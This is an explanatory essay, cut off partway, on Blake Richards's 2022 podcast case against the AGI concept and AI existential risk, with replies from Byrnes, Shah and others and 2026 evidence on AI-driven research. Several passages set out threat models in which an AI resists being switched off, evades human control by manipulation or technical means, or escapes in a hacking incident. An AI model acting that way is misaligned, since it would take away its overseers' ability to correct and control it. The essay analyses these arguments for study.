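# Blake Richards on The Inside View: his case against AGI and AI existential risk

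## The 2022 interview and its setting

Blake Richards is a neuroscientist and AI researcher who studies how brains and artificial neural networks learn. In a 2022 interview on *The Inside View*, a podcast about existential risk from AI, he argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not a coherent concept and said he was not very worried about AI destroying humanity. People who work on AI safety responded, some sharply, and Richards has since extended his case in essays, another interview and a research paper.

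At the time he was an assistant professor at McGill University in Montreal, with posts in the Montreal Neurological Institute and the School of Computer Science, and a core faculty member at Mila, Quebec's AI institute. He had earlier done research on the brainstem. By 2022 much of his work looked for links between machine-learning algorithms and the workings of the cortex and hippocampus, so his scepticism about AGI came from well inside the field. He was still telling people much the same thing a year later. Krohn (2023), in *Universal Principles of Intelligence (Across Humans and Machines), with Prof. Blake Richards*, introduced him to another podcast's listeners as an associate professor who would explain why the AGI concept "isn't real" and why AI poses no existential risk. (His move to Google came afterwards.)

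### What Richards was answering

AGI means AI that can do a very wide range of tasks, usually at least as wide as a human's. The dispute is partly about whether this idea is coherent. Superintelligence means AI that is better than humans at almost every cognitive task.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A world in which people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens would also count. In a March 2022 talk, Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, similarly defined it in terms of an event that could "destroy the entire future" and all that the human species might do with it.

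Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022), a podcast episode from the same month as Carlsmith's talk, describes the hard version of the problem as aligning superhuman systems with human intentions. Ordinary software can also be capable without being aligned. If engineers set a video site's recommender to maximise viewing time, it may do that extremely well by recommending material that nobody at the company wanted to promote.

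Scaling means improving AI by using larger models, more data and more computing power. Its appeal in 2022 rested on scaling laws, which are measured curves in which each tenfold increase in a model's size cuts its error by about the same proportion. The curves describe error on the training task, typically predicting the next word. Much of the argument between Richards and his opponents is about what else a model will be able to do once that error is low enough, which the curves don't predict.

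Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. Richards was responding to the runaway form, often called the singularity, in which each generation is smarter than the last in every respect and AI systems soon surpass humans. Usage has loosened since the interview. Willison (2026), a programmer's weblog, defines the term as "when AI systems help train their successors", which doesn't involve runaway improvement.

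The standard argument for existential risk from AI is that people will probably build AI systems that surpass them at most cognitive tasks, perhaps suddenly if such systems can improve their own successors. Nobody yet has a reliable way to give such a system the goals its makers intend, and most other goals would be easier for it to achieve if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. A sufficiently capable system could therefore get around the people trying to control it, and humanity could lose its future for good.

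This argument has no single standard statement. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlined it that summer from "countless conversations in the AI risk community" and her reading, to list the holes she saw in it. By superhuman systems she meant ones "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". This fairly modest threshold matters for Richards's case because a proof that no machine can be good at everything does not rule out a machine somewhat better than the best human.

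### How the interview came about

Michaël Trazzi hosts the podcast. Its name comes from forecasting, where an inside view is a prediction based on the details of a problem rather than the track record of similar cases. Trazzi says he wants the podcast to be "a place where people discuss their inside views about existential risk from AI". Many of his guests have been alignment researchers who think the risk is serious.

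Trazzi invited sceptics about AI existential risk because he thought it worthwhile to talk with AI researchers "outside of the AI Alignment bubble". He wanted to learn exactly which arguments they accept and reject, and eventually to find the cruxes, the points on which a sceptic would have to change his mind before taking the risk seriously. He had found it useful to understand Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic about AGI, and he thought Richards had a similar philosophical bent. He also urged his readers to learn to state such people's views in their strongest form. One reader objected that the better reason to listen to sceptics was that they might be right. Trazzi answered that talking to several of them had already shown him places where alignment arguments might be wrong or overconfident, though he had not meant to suggest that the sceptics were right.

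The immediate occasion for the interview was half-joking. In the notes to the *Inside View* episode, Trazzi explains that Richards's view of AGI had landed him on an "AGI political compass", an internet meme that places people on a two-axis grid. Judging by the title of the episode's first chapter, "AGI good / AGI not now compass", the axes were whether AGI would be good and how soon it might come. There was also a Twitter thread about who was the edgiest person at Mila. Ethan Caballero, a master's student there, had that reputation, but Richards's name got more likes, and Trazzi presented the interview as a chance to "re-establish the truth".

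The joke reflected a real disagreement between Richards and Caballero, who had been the podcast's previous guest, in an episode called "Scale is All You Need". Caballero was the most vocal local advocate of the idea that bigger models trained on more data would be enough to reach AGI. Richards had argued with him about it on Twitter days before the recording, and he repeated his point on air. He said that large language models transfer impressively to related tasks, meaning that training on one task improves their performance on another, but that nobody had convincingly shown that they transfer to any task one likes. The next guest after Richards was the philosopher Raphaël Millière, in an episode called "Contra Scaling Maximalism". Trazzi was in effect running a debate on scale across three consecutive episodes, and Richards took the middle position that scale was necessary but not sufficient.

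The episode, "AGI Does Not Exist", dates from the late spring of 2022. In it, Richards referred to DeepMind's Gato paper, which came out in May, as recent. On 14 June Trazzi posted selected quotations on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, with a link to the interview on the podcast's site. He cross-posted them to the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers overlap heavily with LessWrong's. The timing can't have helped Richards, a neuroscientist who doubted that AGI was even a meaningful term. LessWrong that week was full of responses to Eliezer Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, and people there were arguing over whether humanity had any chance at all.

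### What they talked about

The recording runs to well over an hour. After the compass, Richards and Trazzi spent about 26 minutes on intelligence and generality. They discussed whether AGI is a coherent concept, whether anyone could build a truly general AI, whether there is a threshold of intelligence that an AI might cross, and how one would measure it. On whether a truly general AI could be built, Richards appealed to the no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result about the limits of learning algorithms. They then spent about six minutes on recursive self-improvement and seven on scale, including the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that general methods with more computing power keep beating methods that build in human knowledge. Richards called it half true. After a short exchange on whether general agents need human-like senses, they discussed Richards's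 own research for almost 27 minutes, starting at the 44-minute mark. In the last chapter, Trazzi asked what would change Richards's mind about scaling and existential risk.

So the neuroscience took as much time as the argument over AGI. It concerns what researchers call the credit assignment problem. When a network makes a mistake, millions of connections may have contributed to it, and to learn from the mistake the network has to change the right ones by the right amounts. Artificial networks do this by backpropagation. The programmer defines a loss L, a single number for how wrong the output is. The algorithm then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and calculates for each connection weight w how much L would change if w changed slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

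Δw = −η ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. It is hard to see how a brain could do the same. Nerve fibres mostly carry signals one way, so the error would need a separate route back, and in the textbook version of the algorithm the return route must have the same connection strengths as the forward one. Richards's research asks whether the cortex reaches a similar result by other means, and what experiment could tell.

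One candidate is burstprop, a learning rule he developed with colleagues. Neurons sometimes fire single spikes and sometimes quick bursts. In burstprop, the overall rate of these events carries the ordinary signal forward, while feedback from higher areas changes the share that are bursts. A connection strengthens when the receiving neuron bursts more than usual and weakens when it bursts less. The change in bursting plays the role of the error term in backpropagation, and it travels through the same connections as other signals. The conversation then moved to reward prediction errors, which are the differences between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, and to the harder problem of linking an action to an outcome a month later.

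Richards's research helps explain how he approaches the word "general", though it isn't an argument about existential risk. He studies particular learning systems in detail, including what they are built to learn and what they learn badly.

### What forum readers saw

Trazzi put a full transcript on the podcast's website. The forum post contained only a short summary in his words and abridged excerpts under seven headings. The cuts made a difference, especially to the claim about generality.

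In his summary, Trazzi wrote that Richards thought a truly general AI impossible even if one considers only economically valuable tasks. Richards had been more careful. He said that the theorem covers all possible tasks, but that for "the set of tasks that we might actually care about", "we don't have a mathematical proof", and he offered an intuition instead. The forum post kept the remark about having no proof but replaced the clearest statement of the distinction with an ellipsis. The excerpt also ended just before Richards made an important concession, that human beings show "an intelligence with a level of generality equivalent to humans is possible". Of an AI somewhat more general than that, he said, "I wouldn't discount it as a possibility."

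Without those lines, Richards could easily seem to define general intelligence so strictly that even people lack it. One LessWrong commenter read him that way and called the point "disappointingly stupid". Another supplied the missing lines and observed that Richards was not making that mistake. A reply said the argument was still extremely poor, because he had ruled out only something that nobody cared about. Trazzi agreed that it was "unfortunate that I cut out certain quotes from their full context" and posted the whole exchange, with his own questions restored. This corrected the misreading but did not persuade anyone to accept Richards's view. The longer excerpt still covers only one of the two objections to the term AGI that Richards announced at its start.

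On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter agreed with every quotation in the post but could not see why any of them should make a person doubt the risk. This was a fair response, since most of the excerpts Trazzi had chosen dealt with scale, architecture and training. He had left out the passage closest to the fear of losing control, in which Richards denies that an AI good at programming would also be good at manipulating people. The thread got to the question of risk only after a second commenter found that passage in the transcript, along with a fuller version of the remarks on self-improvement.

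Two of the post's headings were misleading in smaller ways. One presented long-term credit assignment as if it were one of Richards's reasons for scepticism, and readers debated whether powerful AI needs it. Trazzi then explained that the remark came from the discussion of the lab's research and "was not an 'argument' per se". The other heading was about what would change Richards's mind. Trazzi had told readers they would learn what might change it about existential risk, but the words he quoted are about scale. Richards said that if larger models, with the same architecture and the same way of feeding them data, stopped producing "weird silly behaviors", he would take a step back and consider that scale might be all you need.

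## Whether general intelligence is a coherent idea

Richards and LeCun share an objection to the term AGI that starts from a theorem. In Richards's version it has three steps:

1. No learning algorithm beats every other one on every task.
2. So an AI that is good at literally everything cannot exist.
3. For the smaller set of tasks that people care about, nobody has such a proof. Even so, Richards expects that no single system will cover them all.

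The theorem and the impossibility that follows from it are mathematical results, but the claim about useful tasks is a guess about engineering, and Richards presented it as one. His intuition, which he suspected LeCun shared, was that systems could be "good at a remarkably wide range of things" without covering everything people might want from AI. In the lines missing from the forum post, he also allowed that AI could be as general as humans or somewhat more so. Grace's version of the argument for existential risk doesn't require AI to be more general than that.

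Richards denied that one system would ever do "anything you want". His examples were protein folding, managing traffic, manufacturing new materials and having a conversation about your grandmother's latest visit. He expected some systems to be good at scientific discovery, others at robotics and others at conversation.

### What the theorem rules out

Under the no free lunch theorem for optimisation, every algorithm has the same average performance across all possible optimisation problems (Pfister and Jud, 2025, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*). An algorithm that does better than another on one set of problems must therefore do worse on the rest.

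The version for learning concerns inputs that the learner has not seen. Suppose every input has a label, 0 or 1. Let F be the set of all labellings that agree with the training data, and let acc(A, f) be the share of unseen inputs that learner A gets right when the true labelling is f. Then for every learner A:

(1/|F|) Σ acc(A, f) = 1/2, summing over all f in F

For example, a learner might see labels for six of the eight possible three-bit inputs, all except 011 and 110, with each label equal to the input's first bit. A learner that has picked up this rule will predict 0 for 011 and 1 for 110, but all four ways of labeling those two inputs are consistent with the data.

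| True labels of 011 and 110 | Share this learner gets right | Probability if all completions are equally likely | Probability if a simple rule is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 0 and 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.1 |

If the four completions are equally likely, the learner that follows the rule averages 50%. So does a learner that always predicts the opposite, because any pair of predictions is right twice in one completion, right once in two and wrong twice in the remaining one. With the probabilities in the final column, the learner that follows the rule scores 0.7 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% + 0.1 × 50% + 0.1 × 0% = 80%, and the one that predicts the opposite scores 20%.

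The result therefore depends on the equal weights, under which six examples carry no information about the other two and there is nothing to learn. Pfister and Jud likewise argue that intelligence is useful only in worlds with some regularities, and that one algorithm can do better than another on the problems that arise there. They add that an algorithm with more built-in assumptions is more efficient but suits fewer problems, and its assumptions are more likely to be wrong somewhere.

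Richards is right about this trade-off when he says that a designer must at some point decide where the system will "place its bets". How much generality a system loses by making those bets in our world is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't address. The theorem also doesn't imply that a jack of all trades will be "just mediocre at everything", as Richards put it, once we exclude bizarre tasks that nobody wants done. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that humans are better than apes at everything on Richards's list, and that polymaths are better at those things than the average person.

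Richards did not base his practical claim on the no free lunch theorem. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, wrote a long reply to the interview, *Response to Blake Richards* (2022). He had drafted a section on how people misread the theorem, but deleted it because Richards was making a different argument.

### The evidence from Gato

When Trazzi asked why there would be separate systems, Richards appealed to "the practical realities that one finds when one trains these networks". His most recent example was Gato. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained this single network, with one set of weights, on 604 tasks, including playing games and controlling robots. They turned the data from every task into a flat sequence of tokens and trained the network on it much as one trains a language model on text. According to Richards, their data showed "better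 transfer effects if you train in domain" than if you train on everything.

Richards probably had in mind the paper's chart on transfer, which a LessWrong commenter later checked. It compares how well the network generalises after training in an irrelevant domain, in the relevant one, or in both. The commenter read it as showing that training in both almost always beat training in the relevant domain alone. That is a problem for his argument, though the commenter was reluctant to draw strong conclusions.

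The commenter also thought Richards's claim was trivially true if the amount of training is fixed. A network that gets a thousand practice games of chess will usually play better chess than one that gets five hundred games of chess and five hundred of something else. A better test of whether generality makes a network worse at chess would keep all thousand chess games, add the other games, and see whether its chess declines.

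Gato had mixed results against specialised agents. The survey *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reports that the generalist Gato usually outperformed versions of Gato trained for a single task, the exception being the Atari game Boxing. But it did worse than specialist reinforcement-learning agents, and in robotics it was about level with the best existing system. In the comments on his Effective Altruism Forum post, *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk*, Trazzi offered Gato as evidence against "generality being useful". A commenter replied that it might be weak evidence against the idea that scaling is all you need, but saw no evidence in it against AI risk.

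Later agents of this type did better. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes one that its developers built by taking a language model that could handle images and training it further on robot manipulation, navigation, video games and software use. On many benchmarks it beat or nearly matched systems built for a single task. In one, where a simulated robot must move to an object and pick it up, it succeeded 83% of the time in new scenes, better than a specialised policy that had access to the simulator's true state. So Gato's shortfall against specialists in 2022 was a poor guide to what generalist agents could do two years later.

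There is also a theorem that favours generality. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine want AI to be specialised, but in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (2025) they set out the statistical argument against their own position, which is Stein's paradox. Suppose you have noisy measurements of three or more unrelated quantities. You will get a lower total expected squared error by estimating them together than by estimating each from its own measurement, whatever the true values are. With k measurements x₁ to xₖ, each with the same known variance σ², one such method multiplies every measurement by

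1 − (k − 2)σ² / (x₁² + … + xₖ²)

The improvement is in the total, so the estimate of a single quantity can get worse, and someone who cares only about that quantity may still prefer a specialist. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that learning from everything may take far more computing power, and that a malicious user can more easily poison data pooled from many sources.

### Many intelligences and no single scale

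Richards also rejects AGI because he thinks there are many kinds of intelligence and no single scale on which to rank them. This argument doesn't depend on the theorem or on Gato. He explained it most clearly in his 2023 interview with Krohn on the Super Data Science Podcast. He defines a norm as anything that marks some outcomes as desired and others as undesired, and says "intelligence is the ability to adhere to the norm". Evolution gave people norms to do with safety, food and raising families, and people also follow social norms, such as doing what a colleague asks. Sorting photographs correctly is a norm too. On this account, artificial intelligence is the attempt to build systems that can adhere to the sorts of norms people can.

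Each norm has its own measure of success, and Richards sees no common unit behind them. He is willing to say that a system gets closer to "something like artificial general intelligence" as it improves on more of these measures. But he doesn't think general intelligence is a single quantity that anyone could measure.

Richards may well be right that there is no single scale of intelligence, but one system could still be ahead on every measure. There is no single scale of athletic ability either, and a champion decathlete would still beat almost anyone you know at all ten events. Richards seems to accept this. Citing the progress he had already seen, he told Krohn he was optimistic that AI systems would become "broadly good at most of the things" by which we judge human intelligence, and would keep improving across the whole range as they grew. In 2022 he had expected separate systems for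 separate domains. His denial of a single scale still matters for arguments in which intelligence is one quantity that improves every skill as it increases, such as the argument for runaway self-improvement.

### What people mean by "general"

The LessWrong commenter who found Richards's argument stupid thought that "general" had only ever referred to the useful thing that humans do and machines don't. People worry about AGI because they expect life to change very quickly once a computer can do what they can, and no definition of generality will change that expectation.

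Byrnes made the point more carefully in *Response to Blake Richards*. He wrote that the G in AGI means general "as in not specific", as when we say Boston has nice weather in general, rather than universal, as in a mathematician's general proof. He also suspected that when Richards said "as general as a human", Richards was picturing a fancier version of the AI systems of the day. A very competent person who is asked to fold proteins and doesn't know how will download AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, or, if it doesn't exist, start reading papers and try to invent it.

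Byrnes rewrote Richards's list, putting "building a system for" in front of every item. Folding proteins and managing traffic have almost nothing in common as skills, but working out what sort of system would do each job, and then building it, have quite a lot in common. Byrnes imagined giving the young John von Neumann the scientific literature, a computing cluster, money for staff and thirty years. He thought von Neumann might be able to produce a state-of-the-art protein folder or a robot traffic guard, and that an AI could run whatever calculations von Neumann's brain was running.

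This is a better reply than the one about definitions, because it would work even if training on proteins did not help with traffic. But it assumes that building systems is a fairly unified skill. Byrnes's evidence is the range of things a successful company's founder has to figure out, but a defender of Richards could answer that founders hire specialists.

Richards had raised this possibility himself. He told Trazzi that society has people who specialise in art and people who specialise in science, and that as a whole it is good at both, to some extent. He wondered how far one would call that an AGI. Byrnes answered that he absolutely would, because an AI that can find, build and use other tools and AIs as needed is exactly what he means by the term.

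Trazzi used the same idea to build what he considered the best version of Richards's view, though he did not accept it. Nobody alive could make the latest iPhone from scratch. People manage it collectively because they specialise and teach others what they have learned before they die. It isn't clear that one model, even if nobody ever switched it off, could learn everything that goes into a smartphone or a spaceship. Even if it could, a society of many specialised agents would probably come sooner.

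Another commenter answered that people specialise because their brains are limited. If an AI of a certain capacity can be an expert in only one of two fields, an AI with twice the capacity can be an expert in both. The commenter added that perhaps the thing to fear is a humankind-level AI rather than a human-level one. The reply weakens the analogy with human specialists, but it doesn't affect the economic case, since buyers may still choose specialised systems wherever those are cheaper or more accurate. However, if Trazzi's society of agents can collectively do everything that people do, its safety will depend on how the agents behave together, and whether any one of them is general will hardly matter.

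### LeCun, Hassabis and the case for specialisation

Much better-known people argued over the word again in December 2025. LeCun held that human intelligence is not general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Hassabis used "general" to mean that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Universal intelligence is a technical term for the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments. Richards later co-authored a paper based on AIXI, an idealised agent that would do best by that standard.

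Byrnes drew nearly the same distinction in 2022 but claimed less for the human brain, so Hassabis's version is easier to attack. LeCun and three co-authors attacked it in February in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They answer that real people have finite memory, time and attention. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to universal computers, which they doubt, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots", they write. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. He is good at chess by human standards, but writing a program that plays far better is no longer particularly difficult.

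Their case for building specialised AI is close to Richards's and also uses protein folding as an example. They conclude that people should build one AI for folding proteins and a different one for folding laundry. They cite the no free lunch theorem and argue that if a system spreads finite energy over ever more tasks, the energy for each approaches zero. They also point to negative transfer, in which tasks compete for a network's capacity and performance on them suffers, and to AlphaFold, which made its gains by concentrating on one problem.

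The resource argument only works if effort spent on one task does little for the others, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when they share structure. They also concede a good deal by allowing that one system might match the protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each query to a dedicated part of the network. Some large models already work this way, and to its user such a model is one system that does both jobs.

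The paper proposes replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which it defines as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. It proposes measuring this intelligence by how fast it learns new skills. The paper supports Richards's complaint about the term "AGI", but its definition describes much of what the people he was arguing with are afraid of.

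### Protein folding and your grandmother's visit

Richards's own list allows a more direct test. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose language models can design new proteins using reasoning and code. The models belong to the same family as the ones people chat with, and users can steer the design in ordinary language.

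A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 started from the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 designs in the laboratory, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. According to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 were for one target and only one was for another. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported a 19% hit rate, though in a separate experiment. In another test, the GPT-6 models redesigned the binding loops of antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 new sequences bound.

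GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of the small binding proteins, but specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates went to the laboratory. The 10.9% is the combined score of a general model and several specialised models. The general models did better on a computational benchmark for designing a protein around a given structural feature. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's strongest internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs on this benchmark, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

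Designing a protein is also a different task from the one Richards named. Protein folding, as AlphaFold does it, means predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, and oaoage lists this among the GPT-6 models' remaining weaknesses.

Richards may have meant that no single system would match the best specialist at everything on his list, which the protein results don't refute. But his remarks in the interview better fit the claim that the system that helps with scientific discovery would not be the one you talk to about your grandmother, and that claim was wrong by 2026. When Trazzi asked whether separate systems would do these things, Richards answered "Yeah, exactly" and went on to assign scientific discovery and general conversation to different systems.

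## Self-improvement, evading control and the limits of scale

Richards doubted runaway self-improvement because he expected different AI systems to be good at different things. He called this the specificity argument. He didn't accept that each new version of a self-improving AI would be "just smarter across the board". A new system might be better at programming, protein folding or causal reasoning, he said, but that "doesn't mean it's going to be better at everything". If an AI that was good at coding built one that was even better at it, he expected the result to be only "an AI that's good at writing code".

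He offered this as an intuition, and conceded that AI can to some extent help people "keep getting better and better and better" at building AI. He also imagined the coding AI writing "other AI that might be good at other things". He objected only to the idea of runaway self-improvement.

That last remark weakens his argument more than he seems to have noticed. Suppose each coding AI is 20% better than its predecessor at building AI of every kind. After ten generations, the resulting coding AI is about six times better (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). It still can't fold a protein, but it can write a much better protein-folding program or robot controller than the first coding AI could. No single system has improved at everything, but whoever owns the whole collection has better AI for every task. Richards could answer that better code does little for the specialist systems if they lack good data. This would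 fit his view that people would always have to choose training data carefully.

### Shah's feedback loop

Rohin Shah, a research scientist on DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, commented on the Effective Altruism Forum that he agreed with every quotation in Trazzi's post. When someone posted the fuller remarks on self-improvement, Shah mostly agreed with those too. He accepted that an AI that gets better at coding need not get better at anything else, but he didn't think this ruled out a singularity.

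Shah sees the argument for a singularity as mainly about a feedback loop. More ideas lead to more output, more output supports more "people", and more people have more ideas. He put "people" in quotation marks because AI workers would count. In rich countries, more output no longer leads to many more children. But an AI company can spend extra revenue on chips to run more copies of its AI workers, which would restore the loop even if no single AI were good at everything.

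Shah also thought that recursive self-improvement didn't matter much to the case for risk. It was enough to believe that "AI systems will become significantly more capable than humanity", by whatever route. This is a strong reply, because in the standard argument self-improvement mainly explains why the change might be sudden. Slower progress would give people more warning and more time to correct mistakes. That could lower the risk considerably, but people would still share the world with systems more capable than themselves.

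Whether the loop runs away depends on how strong each link is. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the version that runs through AI research into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. A simplified equation shows what matters. Let A be the quality of AI software and g its growth rate, with the stock of chips fixed. Then

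g = k A^(ab − d)

Here a is how strongly research labour rises with A, b is how strongly total effort rises with labour, d is how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and k is a constant. Progress speeds up if ab is larger than d and slows down if it is smaller. For example, with the invented values a = 1 and d = 0.3, each doubling of A makes progress about 15% faster if b is 0.5 and about 7% slower if b is 0.2.

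Richards's argument amounts to a reason to expect b to be low. Besides writing code, researchers choose questions, run experiments and judge results. If AI can only write the code, the speed at which people do the rest will limit progress. When coding takes half the time in a project, even an infinitely fast coder can only double the project's speed. If AI does 90% of the work, the limit is a tenfold speedup. Runaway progress would therefore need AI that could do nearly all of AI research, but that AI wouldn't have to do unrelated tasks such as managing traffic.

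### AI research by AI in 2026

The most direct attempt to measure this loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, an unusual degree of access. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the main finding is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration was due to AI.

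Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

Several forecasters changed their minds anyway. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect what they call a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

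Davidson took the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and as moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. AI labour had roughly doubled the pace without a matching acceleration in computing power, which he thought ruled out the strictest views about bottlenecks. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back a little later on. Whether the loop would accelerate by itself "Still could go either way", he wrote.

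So far, people and AI systems have divided the work much as Richards's concession would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, and their agents were succeeding more often at increasingly complex tasks. People at the company still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

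That leaves the question of whether AI systems that are good at coding are also good at the rest of research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measure of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. On METR's original plot, the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

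Models are still worse at tasks that require judgment than at coding, which gives Richards some support. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is how models are trained. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but badly for choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for a year whether the choice was right.

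This has become one of the main points in dispute. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel opened his interview with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, by asking whether AI research is checkable enough for recursive self-improvement. They later discussed whether AI needs the skills it can't be trained on. If it doesn't, Richards could be wrong about runaway self-improvement even if he is right about specificity.

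Figures from inside OpenAI also complicate his picture. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Richards expected the gaps to fall between domains, such as programming and persuasion, but some of the largest gaps at OpenAI are within programming.

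The same kind of data makes the time horizons look less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and finds that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so the early part of the trend looks better than it was. This matters less for recent agents, which complete nearly half of research tasks of two to four hours at OpenAI.

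### Manipulating people and avoiding control

Richards also used the specificity argument against the idea that a self-improving AI would know how to evade human control. "I think you'd have to create an AI that specializes in that", he said. Otherwise the master AI that programs the others would somehow also have to know how to manipulate people, and he didn't expect a very good programmer to be "particularly good at manipulating people".

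The person who posted this passage on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it showed that generality was at least a risk factor, since deception would be harder for future systems if they turned out narrow. But they also noted that language models already showed strong potential at both writing code and persuasion. These models learn from text that contains programs, arguments, negotiations and sales pitches, so nobody has to build a separate system for persuasion. The specificity argument is weakest here because it treats coding and persuasion as separate skills, when language models learn them together.

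Shah thought it very plausible that the first coding AIs would be poor manipulators, but replied that a system with strong technical skills might escape control without manipulating anyone. METR has since investigated how AI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is weak evidence of whether agents can manipulate people, but it makes the technical route Shah described easier to take seriously.

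### Why scale would not be enough

"Will scale be literally all you need? No, I don't think so", Richards told Trazzi. He did not dispute that scale was necessary, but he thought it insufficient for two reasons. First, people would always have to decide what data to train a system on. Second, he expected systems with the right architecture for a type of problem, meaning the way a network's parts connect and pass information to each other, to keep outperforming those without it.

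One of his examples was the transformer, the architecture that the language model GPT-3 depends on. It works out, for each word, how much weight to give the words around it. Another was diffusion, which newer image generators such as DALL-E 2 use to turn random noise into a picture in small steps. Richards said both inventions were less than five years old, so it was "silly to say that scale was the only thing that was necessary". His personal bet was that new ways of using transformers "plus other stuff" would bring another step change.

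Shah disagreed slightly. He expected that an older architecture could have produced GPT-3 given significantly more parameters, data and computing power, but that the cost was so high that nobody would have done it yet. Trazzi thought Richards would accept the point about cost, but wasn't sure whether Richards also thought it was impossible in principle.

The difference matters because of how scaling laws work. Suppose a network's error is C × N^(−α), where N is its size, C depends on the architecture and α is 0.1. An architecture that lowers C by 10% reduces error as much as making the old network about 2.9 times larger (0.9^(−10)). A rich enough company could keep the old architecture and pay for the larger network. But if the better architecture has a larger α, its advantage grows with size, and eventually no company can afford enough scale to make up for the worse architecture.

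Events since 2022 mostly favour Richards's middle position. AI companies have used far more computing power, but they have also changed how they train their models. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in code and mathematics, as Newsroom America notes. Davidson also cites it as an example of progress that came more easily than before, rather than from greater research effort. These methods may have begun to work well only once the underlying models were large enough, as a believer in scale could reply, but that would still mean scale alone was not enough.

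### Credit assignment and Montezuma's Revenge

While discussing his laboratory's research in the interview, Richards gave long-term credit assignment as an example of something AI systems could not do. It means connecting an action to an outcome that comes much later, such as a month afterwards. A shopkeeper who changes supplier in May and loses customers in June has done many other things in between, and any of them might be the cause.

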